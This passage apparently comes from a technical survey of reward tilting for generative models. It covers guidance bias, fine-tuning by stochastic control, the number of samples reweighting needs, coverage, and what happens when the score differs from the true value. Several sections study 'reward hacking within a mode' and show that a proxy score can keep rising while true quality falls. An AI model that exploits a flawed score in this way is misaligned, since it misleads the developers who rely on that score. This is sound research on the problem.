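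*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) derives the resulting error in closed form and shows that, as the steps become small, the random errors of the samples average out but a bias remains. With one sample and a smooth score, the guidance follows $\lambda\nabla\mathbb{E}[s(y)\mid y_t=x]$ instead of $\nabla\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda s(y)}\mid y_t=x]$. In the example with outputs A, B and D, this guidance would favour the state that always becomes B.

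The Gaussian example with a linear score hides this bias, because the two gradients are equal there. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore study Gaussian base models with the quadratic score $s(y) = -(y-a)^2$, or its equivalent in several dimensions. For a base with mean 0 and variance 1 and a best output at $a = 1$, their formulas give:

| $\lambda$ | Mean, exact tilt | Mean, one sample | Variance, exact tilt | Variance, one sample |
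|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.076 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 1.261 | 0.143 | 0.002 |

The exact tilt approaches the best output from below, while the one-sample version overshoots it. The one-sample version also shrinks the variance exponentially, multiplying it by $e^{-2\lambda v}$, whereas the exact tilt multiplies it by $1/(1+2\lambda v)$. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking within a mode, or cluster of similar outputs.

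Choosing a smaller $\lambda$ does not fix the error, because the one-sample version moves too far from the base and also scores lower than an exact tilt with the same KL divergence. At $\lambda=1$, its average score is −0.14 and its divergence from the base is 1.15, compared with −0.44 and 0.44 for the exact tilt. An exact tilt with a divergence of 1.15 would average −0.10.

The benefit of extra samples grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that outputs made with $k$ samples can be paired with one-sample outputs so that the two outputs in each pair are at most $C\sqrt{\log k}$ apart, where the constant $C$ does not depend on the dimension.

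Their remedy is to damp the tilt strength early on. For the quadratic score, the exact gradient equals the one-sample gradient divided by $1 + 2\lambda v_t$, so the schedule

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda v_t}$$

recovers the exact tilt at no extra cost when the base is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. At $\lambda = v = 1$, it starts at one third and rises to 1 as the output takes shape. For other base models, they treat $v$ as a setting to tune.

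The schedule also depends on the shape of the score. With a linear score, one sample already gives the correct gradient, so damping would introduce an error. At $\lambda = v = 1$, the mean would shift by 0.47 instead of 1.

### Choosing between distant groups of outputs

The other failure concerns base models with several modes. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove it for two equally likely modes, centred at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, with a score of 0 for non-negative outputs and $-R$ for negative ones. The exact tilt gives the non-negative side a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$. Plug-in guidance leaves this probability at one half for any finite number of samples, because the score is constant on each side and so has zero gradient there.

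This case is extreme because the score is flat. With a smooth score, the average gradient reflects the chance of ending in the other group. But much of that information comes from rare samples that land between the groups, so a run with few samples can easily miss it.

Best-of-$n$ can choose between the groups because it compares finished outputs. Running $n$ guided generations and keeping the best gives the better group a probability of $1 - 2^{-n}$. If $\lambda R = 2$, the exact tilt gives that group a probability of 0.88. Best-of-3 comes close at 0.875, but best-of-10 overshoots at 0.999, so $n$ has to be chosen to suit the tilt.

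Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested a base model that samples uniformly from a two-dimensional checkerboard, using $\lambda=10$ and a score that peaks at one point. All the best-of-$n$ rows use one-sample guidance.

| Method | Average score | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One sample | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight samples | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
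| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Eight samples close only about a quarter of the gap in average score. Best-of-2 closes it fully, and best-of-4 overshoots unless it is damped. A developer can see this only because the exact tilt is known here.

An experiment with the image generator FLUX.1 rewarded blue pixels. Ordinary guidance turned a picture of an artist with candles into a flat blue image, while damped guidance kept the artist and the candles. These are individual images with no exact tilt for comparison, so they illustrate the effect of damping but don't show how close it comes to the target.

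### Fine-tuning by stochastic control

Another approach is to train the correction into the model. Stochastic control treats generation as a random process that a controller can push at each moment. If $u_t$ is the push and $\sigma_t$ the amount of random noise added at time $t$, the controller minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt - \lambda\,s(y)\right].$$

The first term equals the KL divergence between the controlled and original paths from the same starting noise. This looks like the KL-regularised objective, but Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that its solution is generally not the tilt. The optimal joint distribution of starting noise and output is

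$$p^*(z,y) = \frac{p(z,y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{H(z)}, \qquad H(z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid z\bigr].$$

The controller tilts the outputs reachable from each starting noise $z$ but cannot make a good $z$ more likely. If the process adds no noise along the way, each $z$ leads to only one output, so the optimal control has no effect.

In the Gaussian example with a linear score, the mean shifts by $\lambda v(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the starting noise and the output. If the starting noise accounts for half of the output's variance, the mean shifts by half the intended amount.

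The remedy is a noise schedule that makes the output independent of the starting noise, so that $H(z)$ is constant. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a schedule memoryless. For the straight path used here, they use $\sigma_t^2 = 2(1-t)/t$, which is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. They prove that some other schedules are also memoryless, but that only this one lets a developer switch to any noise schedule after fine-tuning, including one with no noise.

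Adjoint Matching, the training method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, runs the current model from noise to output and computes the gradient of the score there. It then carries this gradient backward along the path using the base model's derivatives, and trains the control to match the result at each time. The full backward equation also has terms containing derivatives of the control, which the method drops because they average to zero at the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the simplified quantity is generally not the true gradient along the path, although using it leaves the optimal solution unchanged.

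Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss, so in principle training cannot converge to anything else. The proof treats the control as an arbitrary function, and with a network of limited capacity the loss may have other critical points. They also assume a perfectly trained base model and a score with a usable gradient, which excludes scores computed by a program that returns only 0 or 1.

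### Many small tilts

Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, avoid gradients of the score. They start from a formula for the tilted velocity as a weighted average,

$$g_t^\lambda(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-z)\,e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid y_t = x\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid y_t = x\bigr]},$$

and differentiate it with respect to $\lambda$:

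$$\frac{\partial g_t^\lambda(x)}{\partial\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda\bigl(y-z,\; s(y) \mid y_t = x\bigr).$$

The velocity changes in the directions correlated with high scores. This extends to a moving state the earlier result that the average score rises at a rate equal to its variance. In the Gaussian example, the covariance is $v(1-t)/V_t$ at every tilt strength, which matches the correction found above.

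Potaptchik and colleagues give an explicit algorithm that raises $\lambda$ in small steps of size $\delta$. In each round, it draws outputs from the current model, scores them, mixes them with fresh noise and trains the next velocity by least squares. They prove that the minimiser is accurate to first order, with an error of order $\delta^2$ per step.

An implicit version removes this error. It trains the new velocity $\hat g$ toward

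$$g_t^\lambda(y_t) + \bigl(e^{\delta s(y)} - 1\bigr)\bigl(y - z - \hat g_t(y_t)\bigr),$$

treating the $\hat g$ inside the target as fixed during each update. Setting the average difference between $\hat g$ and its target to zero gives back the weighted average for strength $\lambda+\delta$, so the unique fixed point is exact for a step of any size. Large steps are still risky in practice. With $\delta = 1$ and a score of 3, the factor in the first bracket is 19, and a few such outputs can dominate a training batch.

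Both versions draw noise and output independently, so they need no memoryless schedule. But the proofs assume each round samples from the right distribution and solves its regression exactly. Potaptchik and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate over rounds and suggest importance weights or extra sampling steps to correct them. They report state-of-the-art results on simulated particle systems and competitive results when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5.

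Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, developed essentially the same idea at the same time, but in terms of diffusion models. They split a tilt of strength $\lambda$ into $N$ tilts of strength $\lambda/N$ and update $\nabla\log\pi_t$ by a covariance with the score. Each update, if computed exactly, has an error of order $1/N^2$, so the total error after $N$ updates is of order $1/N$ if earlier errors do not grow.

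Their theorem assumes that the score grows at most linearly with the size of the output, but this doesn't guarantee that the tilt exists. If each output is a number that serves as its own score, the earlier example of exponentially distributed scores meets the assumption but has no tilt at $\lambda \ge 1$. The formula still gives finite values at every partly denoised state for these $\lambda$. Pachebat and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a linear score, where the exact answer is known.

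Some newer generators produce an output in one or a few steps, which leaves little or no sampling path to correct. In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) train such models on preference pairs with the DPO loss. They estimate the probabilities the loss needs, which these models don't provide, from how many generated samples fall near each output. They prove that the result approaches the DPO optimum as the number of samples grows. For images and proteins, they measure closeness in the feature space of a pretrained network, because distances between raw data can miss similarities in image content and depend on a protein's rotation and position.

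### Scores that only shift the model's input

Most fine-tuning methods need a new training run for each score. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restricting the scores to linear and quadratic functions of a feature vector.

The linear case shows why this works. Given state $x$, the density of the output is proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,x\cdot y}{(1-t)^2} - \frac{t^2\|y\|^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right).$$

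Multiplying by $e^{\lambda a\cdot y}$ has the same effect as replacing $x$ with $x + \lambda a(1-t)^2/t$, so the tilted model's prediction at $x$ is the base model's prediction at this shifted input. A quadratic score also changes the model's input noise level.

The result is exact for a perfect model. For a trained network, the shift can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, especially near $t=0$, where the shift grows without limit. Karczewski and colleagues limit this problem by adding a small quadratic term.

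They train an image model to generate a CLIP embedding, a vector that summarises the image's content, along with each image, because few useful scores are linear in pixels. A widely used aesthetic score is linear in this embedding. During generation, they shift only the embedding's inputs. They measure the score in standard deviations of the base model's outputs and multiply this standardised score by $\lambda$.

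To check the result, they drew 1,024 images from the untilted model for each of 24 ImageNet classes and reweighted them by $e^{\lambda s}$ to estimate the exact tilt. Up to $\lambda = 3.5$, the steered images matched this estimate in average aesthetic score and in precision, the share of images whose features lie close to those of a real image of the same class. At $\lambda = 3.5$, the aesthetic score had risen from 4.71 to 5.37 and precision had fallen from 0.62 to 0.59. Best-of-16 gave almost the same figures but used 16 times as much compute.

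The agreement is encouraging but approximate. At $\lambda = 3.5$, a few images carry most of the weight, and the 1,024 samples are equivalent to only about 18 equally weighted samples per class. The result also depends on the size of the small quadratic term, which in theory makes no difference because the embeddings all have length 1. At the size Karczewski and colleagues chose, the scores of the generated embeddings overshoot the exact tilt even where the image scores match it.

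At $\lambda = 10$, the generated embeddings score about nine standard deviations above the untilted average for their class. If scores were normally distributed, an exact tilt would shift the average by a similar amount, but the base model would produce a score that high only about once in $10^{19}$ draws. Checking the result by reweighting the base model's samples is therefore infeasible, and Karczewski and colleagues do not estimate the exact tilt beyond $\lambda = 3.5$.

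The images match their embeddings less closely at that strength. The cosine similarity between the generated embedding and the embedding of the finished image falls from 0.81 at $\lambda=3.5$ to 0.72 at $\lambda=10$. At $\lambda=12$, the images themselves score 5.81, only 2.3 standard deviations above the base model's average, and precision is down to 0.51.

A test on molecules was stricter because the generator, MolGPT, assigns each molecule an exact probability, so whole distributions can be compared. Karczewski and colleagues trained it to take noisy molecular features as an extra input, then steered it toward six chemical properties. The steered model's KL divergence from the exact tilt was still 51–56% of the untilted model's. For all but weak tilts, best-of-$n$ from the untilted model gave a better trade-off between property and divergence. Best-of-$n$ needed a median of 8 draws to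 match the steered model at a moderate strength and 58 at the strongest.

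## How many samples a given tilt needs

Suppose a developer can score outputs correctly but can only draw samples from the base model. Approximating $p_\lambda$ can then take a very large number of samples, even when the tilt strength is moderate.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling turns base draws into exact draws from the tilt. Let $M$ be the highest score that the base model can reach. The developer draws an output $y$, accepts it with probability $e^{\lambda(s(y)-M)}$, and otherwise discards it and tries again. The probability of drawing and accepting $y$ is $p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}/e^{\lambda M}$, which is proportional to $p_\lambda(y)$, so the method doesn't need $Z(\lambda)$. Summing over outputs gives the acceptance rate:

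$$\frac{Z(\lambda)}{e^{\lambda M}} = \frac{1}{C}, \qquad C = \max_y \frac{p_\lambda(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Each accepted output therefore takes $C$ draws on average, where $C$ is the largest factor by which the tilt raises any output's probability. In the four-output example at $\lambda=1$, the developer always accepts output D but accepts outputs C, B and A 37%, 14% and 5% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is 17%, or an average of 5.9 draws per accepted output.

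The developer has to know $M$ or an upper bound on it. A bound that is one point too high still gives exact samples, but it divides the acceptance rate by $e^\lambda$. If scores have no upper bound, exact rejection sampling is impossible.

### Reweighting and the effective sample size

Self-normalised reweighting keeps all $n$ draws and gives the $i$-th a weight $w_i = e^{\lambda s(y_i)}$. It estimates the tilted average of any quantity $h$ by

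$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,h(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The sum of the weights replaces the unknown $nZ(\lambda)$. To get a single output, the developer picks one of the draws with probability proportional to its weight, a method called soft best-of-$n$. Reweighting doesn't need $M$, but it only approximates the tilt.

Its accuracy depends on how unequal the weights are. The chi-square divergence measures this:

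$$\chi^2(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_\lambda(y)}{p_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right] = \frac{Z(2\lambda)}{Z(\lambda)^2}-1.$$

This is the quantity $V$ from the bound on soft best-of-$n$. The effective sample size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. For large $n$, the sum of the weights is close to $nZ(\lambda)$ and the sum of their squares is close to $nZ(2\lambda)$. The effective fraction of the sample is therefore

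$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n^2 Z(\lambda)^2}{n Z(2\lambda)} = \frac{1}{1+\chi^2}.$$

In the example, $Z(1)=3.428$ and $Z(2)=31.08$, so at $\lambda=1$, $1+\chi^2$ is 2.64 and the effective fraction is 38%. The effective fraction falls to 11% at $\lambda=2$.

| $\lambda$ | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $1+\chi^2$ | $C$ | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 38% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 11% |
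| 3 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 6.7% |
| $\to\infty$ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5% |

The middle three columns always increase from left to right because they are the geometric mean, the ordinary mean and the maximum of the ratio $p_\lambda/p_0$ over the tilt's outputs. All three approach $1/p_0(T)$, which is 20 here. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds showing that reweighting is accurate for every bounded quantity once $n$ is much larger than $1+\chi^2$.

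The effective sample size computed from the weights of a single batch can be misleading. At $\lambda=3$, a batch that lacks D but has the other outputs in their base proportions gives an effective fraction of 19%, nearly three times the true value. About 60% of batches of ten lack D. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes dividing $n$ by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. This measure can mislead in a similar way because, as Phan and colleagues note, that divergence cannot exceed $\log n$. For a batch of 100, the limit is about 4.6, however far the tilt is from the base.

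### The exp(KL) threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that reweighting generally needs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_0))$ draws. The KL divergence, $L$, is the average of $\log R(y)$ under the tilt, where $R(y) = p_\lambda(y)/p_0(y)$. The result requires $\log R(y)$ to be close to $L$ for nearly all outputs of the tilt. If $t$ is large and $\log R(y)$ typically differs from $L$ by much less than $t$, then $e^{L+t}$ draws are enough and $e^{L-t}$ are too few.

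The lower limit has a short proof. The average of $R$ over base draws is 1, so the base model produces an output with $R > a$ with probability at most $1/a$. A batch of $e^{L-t}$ draws therefore has a chance of at most

$$e^{L-t}\cdot e^{-(L-t/2)} = e^{-t/2}$$

of containing any output with $\log R > L - t/2$. Under the concentration condition, nearly all the tilt's probability is on such outputs. At $t=10$, the batch contains none of them more than 99% of the time. The normalised weights still sum to one, so reweighting assigns all the probability to outputs that the tilt almost never produces, and nothing in the calculation signals a failure.

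For example, suppose a response has 100 independent tokens, each good with probability one half, and we tilt by the number of good tokens until 90% are good. This requires $\lambda = \log 9 \approx 2.2$ and gives a KL divergence of 36.8, so the threshold is about $10^{16}$ draws. The standard deviation of $\log R$ is 6.6, which leaves the threshold uncertain by a factor of several hundred. Using $1+\chi^2$ instead would give $3\times10^{21}$, a large overestimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this binomial case to argue against choosing sample sizes by variance. The divergence grows in proportion to response length and the standard deviation only as its square root, so for longer responses the uncertainty in the threshold's logarithm is smaller relative to the logarithm itself.

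Without concentration, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ can be far below the number of samples needed. Suppose a model answers correctly once in a million draws, and a tilt raises its accuracy to one half. The KL divergence is 6.2, so $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 500, but 500 draws contain a correct answer only 0.05% of the time. In all other batches, reweighting gives an estimated accuracy of zero.

The upper limit is also loose. Even with perfect concentration, the theorem for self-normalised weights requires $t \approx 24$, or 26 billion times $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ draws, to limit the chance of a sizeable error to 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight and that they aimed only to locate the threshold.

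In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) study estimates of a rare event's probability, but their result also covers estimates of $Z(\lambda)$ from base draws. Over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate's relative error vanishes if and only if $R(y)/n$ tends to zero in probability for outputs $y$ drawn from the tilt. If base scores are normally distributed with variance 1, $\log R$ has mean $\lambda^2/2$ and standard deviation $\lambda$ under the tilt. When $\lambda$ is large and $n$ is exactly $\exp(\mathrm{KL}) = e^{\lambda^2/2}$, half of the tilt's probability is on outputs with $R > n$, which the batch usually misses, so the estimate of $Z$ is typically about half its true value. The estimate becomes accurate as $\lambda$ grows only if $n = e^{\lambda^2/2+t}$ with $t$ growing faster than $\lambda$.

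### Bounded and unbounded scores

How quickly the cost rises with $\lambda$ depends on the highest scores that the base model can produce. Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits for weighted empirical approximations of tilted distributions*, measure the error of a reweighted sample by the largest gap, over all thresholds, between its probability of scoring below the threshold and the tilt's. For a continuous score and fixed $\lambda$, they prove that this error is of order

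$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{n}}.$$

They then let $\lambda$ grow with $n$. Suppose the scores have a maximum and that the base model's probability of coming within $x$ of it shrinks like $x^\alpha$. In that case $1+\chi^2$ grows like $\lambda^\alpha$, and there are three possibilities:

- If $n$ grows faster than $1+\chi^2$, the reweighted sample approaches the tilt.
- If the two grow in proportion, only a limited number of draws fall near the maximum. Their random positions affect the result however large $n$ becomes, so the error does not vanish.
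- If $n$ grows more slowly, the highest-scoring draw takes nearly all the weight, and reweighting becomes best-of-$n$.

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 1 and $1+\chi^2$ is about $\lambda/2$. At $\lambda=100$, 10,000 draws are therefore equivalent to about 200 equally weighted ones.

Unbounded scores require many more samples than bounded ones. When both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 1 and $\lambda=5$, $1+\chi^2$ is 8.7 for evenly spread scores and $e^{25} \approx 7\times10^{10}$ for normally distributed ones. The KL threshold for the normal scores is lower, at $e^{12.5} \approx 270{,}000$, but it also grows faster than any power of $\lambda$. Iyer and colleagues claim that this difference between bounded and unbounded scores holds in general, though they describe part of their argument for unbounded scores as heuristic.

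Chi-square divergence can also overstate how many samples a tilt needs. If base scores follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, the chi-square divergence is infinite at $\lambda = 1/2$, but the KL divergence is only 0.31. Reweighting still converges, but more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees that cover such cases.

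When the top set has positive base probability, the number of samples needed stays bounded however large $\lambda$ gets. Iyer and colleagues illustrate one of their theorems with a fair die and let $\lambda$ grow only like $c\log n$ with $c < 1/6$. This restriction is unnecessary because, by their definition, $1+\chi^2$ never exceeds 6 for a die, so the theorem holds however fast $\lambda$ grows.

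A bounded score can still require many samples if it is a sum of many parts. When independent scores are added, their exponents $\alpha$ add too, so a sum of $d$ independent, evenly spread scores has $1+\chi^2 \approx (\lambda/2)^d$. With $d=20$ and $\lambda=10$, this is about $10^{14}$.

Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* that the number of samples needed is not specific to reweighting. They show that for bounded outputs, in the worst case over base distributions and in the limit of large $n$, no estimator using the same draws has a smaller chance than reweighting of an error above $r/\sqrt{n}$, for any $r$.

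Mandal and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability would have to move to turn the reweighted sample into the tilt. In $d$ dimensions, with $d$ large enough, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many draws. Direct samples from the tilt would have the same rate, so tilting does not cause this dependence on dimension. The constants in the bound grow exponentially with $\lambda$, and they acknowledge that this limits its practical use. For bounded scores in one dimension, the results of Iyer and colleagues suggest that such growth comes from the proof.

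### Drawing one output is cheaper than estimating the constant

A developer who wants only one output from the tilt doesn't need an accurate estimate of $Z(\lambda)$. In the example at $\lambda=1$, rejection sampling accepts at least one of 25 draws more than 99% of the time. If the developer returns an arbitrary draw after 25 rejections, the output's distribution is within 0.01 of the tilt in total variation distance. By contrast, estimating $Z(1)$ with a standard error of 1% takes about 16,000 draws.

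Block and Shetty prove a general version of this difference. They define the coverage profile as the share of the tilt's probability on outputs that it makes at least $a$ times as likely:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_a = \Pr_{p_\lambda}\!\left(\frac{p_\lambda(y)}{p_0(y)} \ge a\right).$$

A low value of the coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_a$ means good coverage, despite the name. If $\mathrm{Cov}_a$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$, then about $a\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough to produce one output from a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the tilt. Estimating $Z$ to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes more draws, by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$. It also depends on the average of the profile up to $a$, which is always at least as large as the profile's value at $a$.

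The profile also helps when $C$ is infinite. With normal scores of variance 1 and $\lambda=1$, only 1% of the tilt's probability is on outputs with a ratio above 17. Exact rejection sampling is impossible in this case, but accepting an error of about 1% makes it possible with 80 draws, up to a constant factor. Knowing only the KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee, because a small part of the tilt may be on extremely rare outputs. In the worst case, the number of draws is exponential in $\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon$.

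### Coverage

All of these sample requirements come from poor coverage. Let $m$ be the total base probability of the improved outputs. The chance that $n$ independent draws include none of them is $(1-m)^n \approx e^{-mn}$, which is about 37% after $1/m$ draws and 5% after $3/m$. Beh and colleagues use the same argument to show that $n$ must grow faster than $1/m$ for an estimate of $m$ to become reliable.

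If $m$ is one in a million, selection needs roughly a million draws to produce one improved output. Repeated rounds of selection and retraining initially need as many draws, because selection cannot favour an output that has not yet been drawn.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that coverage of good responses is necessary and sufficient for post-training and best-of-$n$ to succeed. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives to real text, but this can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose one model underestimates the probability of every good response by a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, while another is exactly right on 99% of good responses and underestimates the remaining 1% by a factor of $e^{1000}$. Both have a divergence of 10 from the distribution of good responses, and hence the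 same cross-entropy on them. The first model needs about 22,000 draws to produce a good response, whereas a single draw from the second is almost always good.

Chen and colleagues' main result is that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage generalises from training data faster than cross-entropy does. In particular, coverage avoids a spurious dependence on sequence length. They also study ways to improve coverage directly, including choosing which saved version of a model to use.

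### Whether training or step-by-step search avoids the cost

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a cleverer algorithm could find rare good responses without so many draws. They consider models of the form

$$p_\theta(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)/\beta},$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a vector of $d$ features and the parameter vector $\theta$ is what training adjusts. The algorithm does not know the features in advance. It learns about a response only by drawing it, and it pays separately for draws and for scores. With weak access, it can draw only from the base model. With strong access, it can draw from $p_\theta$ for any $\theta$ it chooses, as if training were free.

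Their lower bound holds even with strong access. Suppose an algorithm works for every problem with at most $Y$ responses, scores that vary by at most 1, and a largest ratio $p_\lambda/p_0$ of at most $C$. On some problem it must either ask for at least $Y/8$ scores or make a number of draws of order

$$\min\bigl(e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\bigr).$$

The proof uses a problem with one high-scoring response, unknown to the algorithm, that the base model rarely produces. A trained model is also unlikely to produce it unless $\theta$ already points almost exactly in the right direction. To find the response, the algorithm can either search through a number of directions exponential in $d$ or draw about $C$ responses from the base model.

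The first two terms limit how strong the result is. At $\beta = 0.1$ with 1,000 features, both are $e^5 \approx 148$, so the bound never requires more than on the order of 148 draws, however large $C$ is. At $\beta = 0.02$ with 125,000 features, they rise to $7\times10^{10}$. The bound also concerns the hardest problem in the class, whereas real tasks may offer partial successes that point toward better responses.

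Poor coverage increases the number of draws needed, but not necessarily the number of scores. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scores to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal $J$, whatever the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which needs few scores and a number of draws polynomial in $C$. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests scores only when a pair differs in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. It then fits a reward model, uses rejection sampling to tilt the base model by the fitted reward, scores the results and repeats.

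Each answer from the system SpannerSampling produces still takes on the order of $C$ base draws, up to logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to models of the form $p_\theta$, both while exploring and in its final answer, can use scores efficiently and also run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with $C$.

Step-by-step search can need fewer samples if a model that generates one token at a time can represent the optimal tilt in the same feature-based form. The number of samples then depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. When the tilt doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 steps, the ratio for the whole response is $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$, but the ratio at each step is only 2. The algorithm explores from partial responses and learns a value for how promising each one is.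 Its guarantee requires this value to be a linear function of known features, which is a strong assumption for open-ended text. The function $h_t$ plays a similar role in steering diffusion models, where estimating it is the main difficulty.

### Rare outputs and impossible outputs

A model of the form $p_\theta$, like any other tilt, cannot produce an output that has zero probability under the base model, so neither more draws nor strong access helps. Block and Shetty point out that when the base and target have no outputs in common, no finite number of samples is enough to estimate the normalising constant. A developer then has to change the base model, for example by training it on new data.

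Standard language models give every sequence a nonzero probability. If a developer restricts sampling to the most likely tokens at each step, some sequences become impossible, and lifting the restriction makes them possible again. But the developer cannot distinguish an impossible output from a very rare one by sampling alone. If $n$ draws contain no good output, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that $m$, the probability of a good output, is below about $3/n$.

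If the developer already knows the desired response, the model's token probabilities determine how many samples it takes on average to draw it, and show which tokens make it unlikely. One response may need a single token of probability $10^{-9}$, with every other token nearly certain. Another may need 30 tokens of probability 0.1 each, for a total probability of $10^{-30}$. Independent sampling would produce the first response far sooner. A search that could recognise good partial responses would find the second more easily, because it would need only about ten attempts at each of the 30 tokens, compared with a billion at the first response's one unlikely token.

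## When the score differs from what is wanted

If the score $s$ differs from the true value $v$, the earlier theorems still guarantee that tilting raises the average score, but the average true value can rise, fall, or do first one and then the other.

### Improvement depends on a covariance

Under the exponential tilt, the probability of an output $y$ changes at the rate $p_\lambda(y)\,(s(y)-\mu(\lambda))$, where $\mu(\lambda)$ is the average score. Multiplying by the true value and summing over outputs gives

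$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[v] = \sum_y p_\lambda(y)\,v(y)\,\bigl(s(y)-\mu(\lambda)\bigr) = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\lambda}(v,s).$$

As the tilt gets stronger, the average true value therefore rises while the score and the true value have positive covariance under the current tilt, and falls once the covariance is negative. The covariance depends on the tilt, so a score that agrees well with the true value on base samples can become a poor guide to it under a stronger tilt.

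Suppose that the scores of A, B and C in the four-output example are right, but D, which has a score of 3, has a true value of −2.

| $\lambda$ | Average score | Average true value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.30 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2.55 | −0.70 | −0.99 |

At first, the tilt mostly replaces A with B and C, which raises the average true value. This average peaks at 0.543 near $\lambda = 0.34$, where the covariance is zero. Beyond that point, the loss from D's growing share outweighs the other gains, and from $\lambda \approx 0.63$ the tilted model is worse than the base. The average score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who tracks only the score would not see the decline.

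The curve can rise again after falling. If the base model also produced, once in a million draws, an output whose score and true value were both 4, a strong enough tilt would favour that output over D, and the average true value would climb toward 4.

If the score is $s = v + x$, where $v$ is the true value and $x$ is the error, then $\mathrm{Cov}(v,s) = \mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Cov}(v,x)$. If the error is independent of the true value under the base model, the weight $e^{\lambda s}$ factors into $e^{\lambda v}e^{\lambda x}$, so the two stay independent under every tilt that exists. $\mathrm{Cov}(v,x)$ is then zero, and tilting never lowers the average true value. Tilting does harm only if the errors favour bad outputs strongly enough for the negative covariance to outweigh $\mathrm{Var}(v)$.

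### Why a small average error is not enough

Let $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[(s-v)^2]$ be the mean squared error on base samples, and let $R = p_\lambda/p_0$. The gap between the average score and the average true value is an average over base outputs, weighted by $R$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[s-v]\bigr| = \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R\,(s-v)]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R^2]\;\varepsilon^2} = \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2},$$

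where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence of the tilt from the base. In the example, only D has an error, so $\varepsilon^2$ = 0.05 × 5² = 1.25. At $\lambda = 1$, $1+\chi^2$ is 2.64 and the bound is 1.82, compared with an actual gap of 1.46.

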